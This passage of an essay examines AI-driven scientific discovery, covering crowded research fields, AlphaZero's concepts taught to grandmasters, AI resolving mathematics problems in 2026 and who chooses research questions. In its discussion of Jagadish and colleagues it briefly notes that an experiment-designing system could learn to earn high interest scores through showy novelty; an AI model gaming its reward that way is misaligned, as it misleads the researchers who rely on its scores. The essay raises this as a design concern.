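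These scores are predictions, since nobody made the materials or gave the drugs to patients as part of the study. A score based on present theory may miss a material that works for an unknown reason. A good score on one physical quantity is also not evidence of low cost or few side effects.

Sourati and Evans's study is strong evidence that scientists crowd together and weaker evidence that the alien suggestions work. Their method looks where scientists aren't looking, but still for things people want to find. People chose the properties, such as the ability to turn heat into electricity or treat a disease, and every candidate came from existing literature.

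A language model's judgement of interest can mix these up, because people write more about what they already pay attention to. A designer could separate them by taking goals from people but favouring less popular ways of reaching those goals, much as Sourati and Evans do. The best settings in their study favoured less popular methods only moderately, so even a search that avoids popular methods needs a judgement of what is plausible.

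### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People might also come to understand a discovery after a machine has made it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

The researchers searched AlphaZero's network for patterns of activity that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept a concept only if they could teach it by example to a weaker version of AlphaZero, and they also checked that it was not already common in human games. The teaching test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

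Four grandmasters then solved chess positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions. Their scores rose by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points.

The study had only four players, and some of their gain could have come from practice or from easier positions in the last stage. The scores measure how well the players found AlphaZero's moves, so the study does not show that they won more games afterward. Still, all four got better at finding these moves, which many years of expert training had not taught them to do.

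Schut and colleagues used the teaching test to select concepts that another network could learn, so their result shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar knowledge, but not how much. Many of the rejected patterns may not have been useful concepts, so the 97.6% rejection rate does not measure what people cannot learn.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. The accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in its deeper layers, which contribute more to its strong play. People may therefore be able to learn only a small part of what a very strong system knows.

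The grandmasters' results suggest that a designer could let the agent explore first and then keep the results that people can learn, instead of filtering in advance as OMNI-EPIC does. That would be unsafe wherever an experiment can do harm before anyone has studied it. Chess is an easy case because a bad move hurts nobody and both sides already agree on what counts as winning.

### Mathematics in 2026

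In mathematics, machines can discover a great deal while working only on questions people have chosen. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of results from AI. In November, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem.

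*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines an October release in which OpenAI published full or partial solutions to 372 of about 4,000 problems it had put to a model. Only 78 were counterexamples, so most were general proofs.

The methods could be surprising even though the questions were familiar. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two problems that seemed to him as far apart as possible. The technique replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer had used it in unexpected places himself, but not for these problems. This is one person's account, but it fits Sourati and Evans's view that specialists are badly placed to make some useful connections.

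Defenders of human-interest priors can fairly say that human questions are broad enough to produce major discoveries. But mathematicians had spent decades refining the questions that support this claim. An agent in a new environment has no such list of questions, and the value of a new skill is much harder to check than a proof.

Some mathematicians have also objected to how AI is used on questions that people already find interesting. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could solve major problems but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They see understanding as the real aim and solving problems as a proxy for it. Akshay Venkatesh, also a Fields medallist, had earlier worried in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in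 Math Has Arrived* (2026) that mathematicians may lose the direct experience of understanding.

Their complaint shows that a human-interest prior over goals does not ensure that anyone understands the results. OpenAI's model worked on goals that people clearly found interesting, yet its results still arrived faster than people could absorb them. The observer-based definition handles this problem better, because results that no one has time to study cannot help anyone predict the next ones.

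Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, gives a practical reason to care about understanding. If mathematicians absorbed the ideas in all 372 papers, he expects they would find new uses for them, some of them practical. He adds that this reason disappears for anyone content to let AI do the understanding and applying as well. He has less sympathy for the Association for Human Mathematics, which protested that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". He compares this to the English mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian mathematician, who had asked for his strange new identities. The comparison works well against any rule that a discovery must answer an existing request, but less well as a reply about understanding, since Hardy could study Ramanujan's results.

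### Who picks the next questions

If AI kept resolving the most-discussed problems at the same rate, it would finish the remaining 68 in about 13 months, although the hardest may well come last. Somebody would then have to choose what to ask next. A mathematician's sense of what is worth asking is harder to copy than a list of famous problems. In Gangloff's study, for instance, a language model was much worse at picking out important definitions than important theorems.

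Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an automated science of the mind*, propose a system that invents psychology experiments, simulates the participants and looks for theories that explain the results. Researchers would still choose the questions and say what counts as an explanation. A model scores how interesting each result is, and the score helps determine the next experiment. They warn that the system could learn to get high scores through showy novelty, so they would also reward results that are simple, hold up in other settings and explain several things at once. Experiments with real people would test the best ideas.

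Yang and colleagues want systems that can also reject or rewrite the question they receive, because research often stalls on a bad question. If two theories predict the same result for every available measurement, for example, more computing power will not help researchers choose between them, and someone has to think of a different measurement. Their working example, GALILEO, designs possible drugs and tests them in a laboratory, then uses the results to revise both its theories and its next experiments. GALILEO is evidence that a system can revise a line of research, but people chose the overall aim of finding treatments, so it does not show that a system can choose aims well.

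Even Lila Sciences, which wants AI to run the whole cycle of hypothesis and experiment, expects people to set priorities and allocate resources. In practice, a system could propose thousands of questions and people could fund a few. How the system chooses questions would then matter a great deal, because people could fund only the ones it proposed.

One could judge a question by how much later work builds on it, whether it came from a person or a machine. But if machines do most of that work, people would still have to decide whether a question useful only to machines was worth asking.
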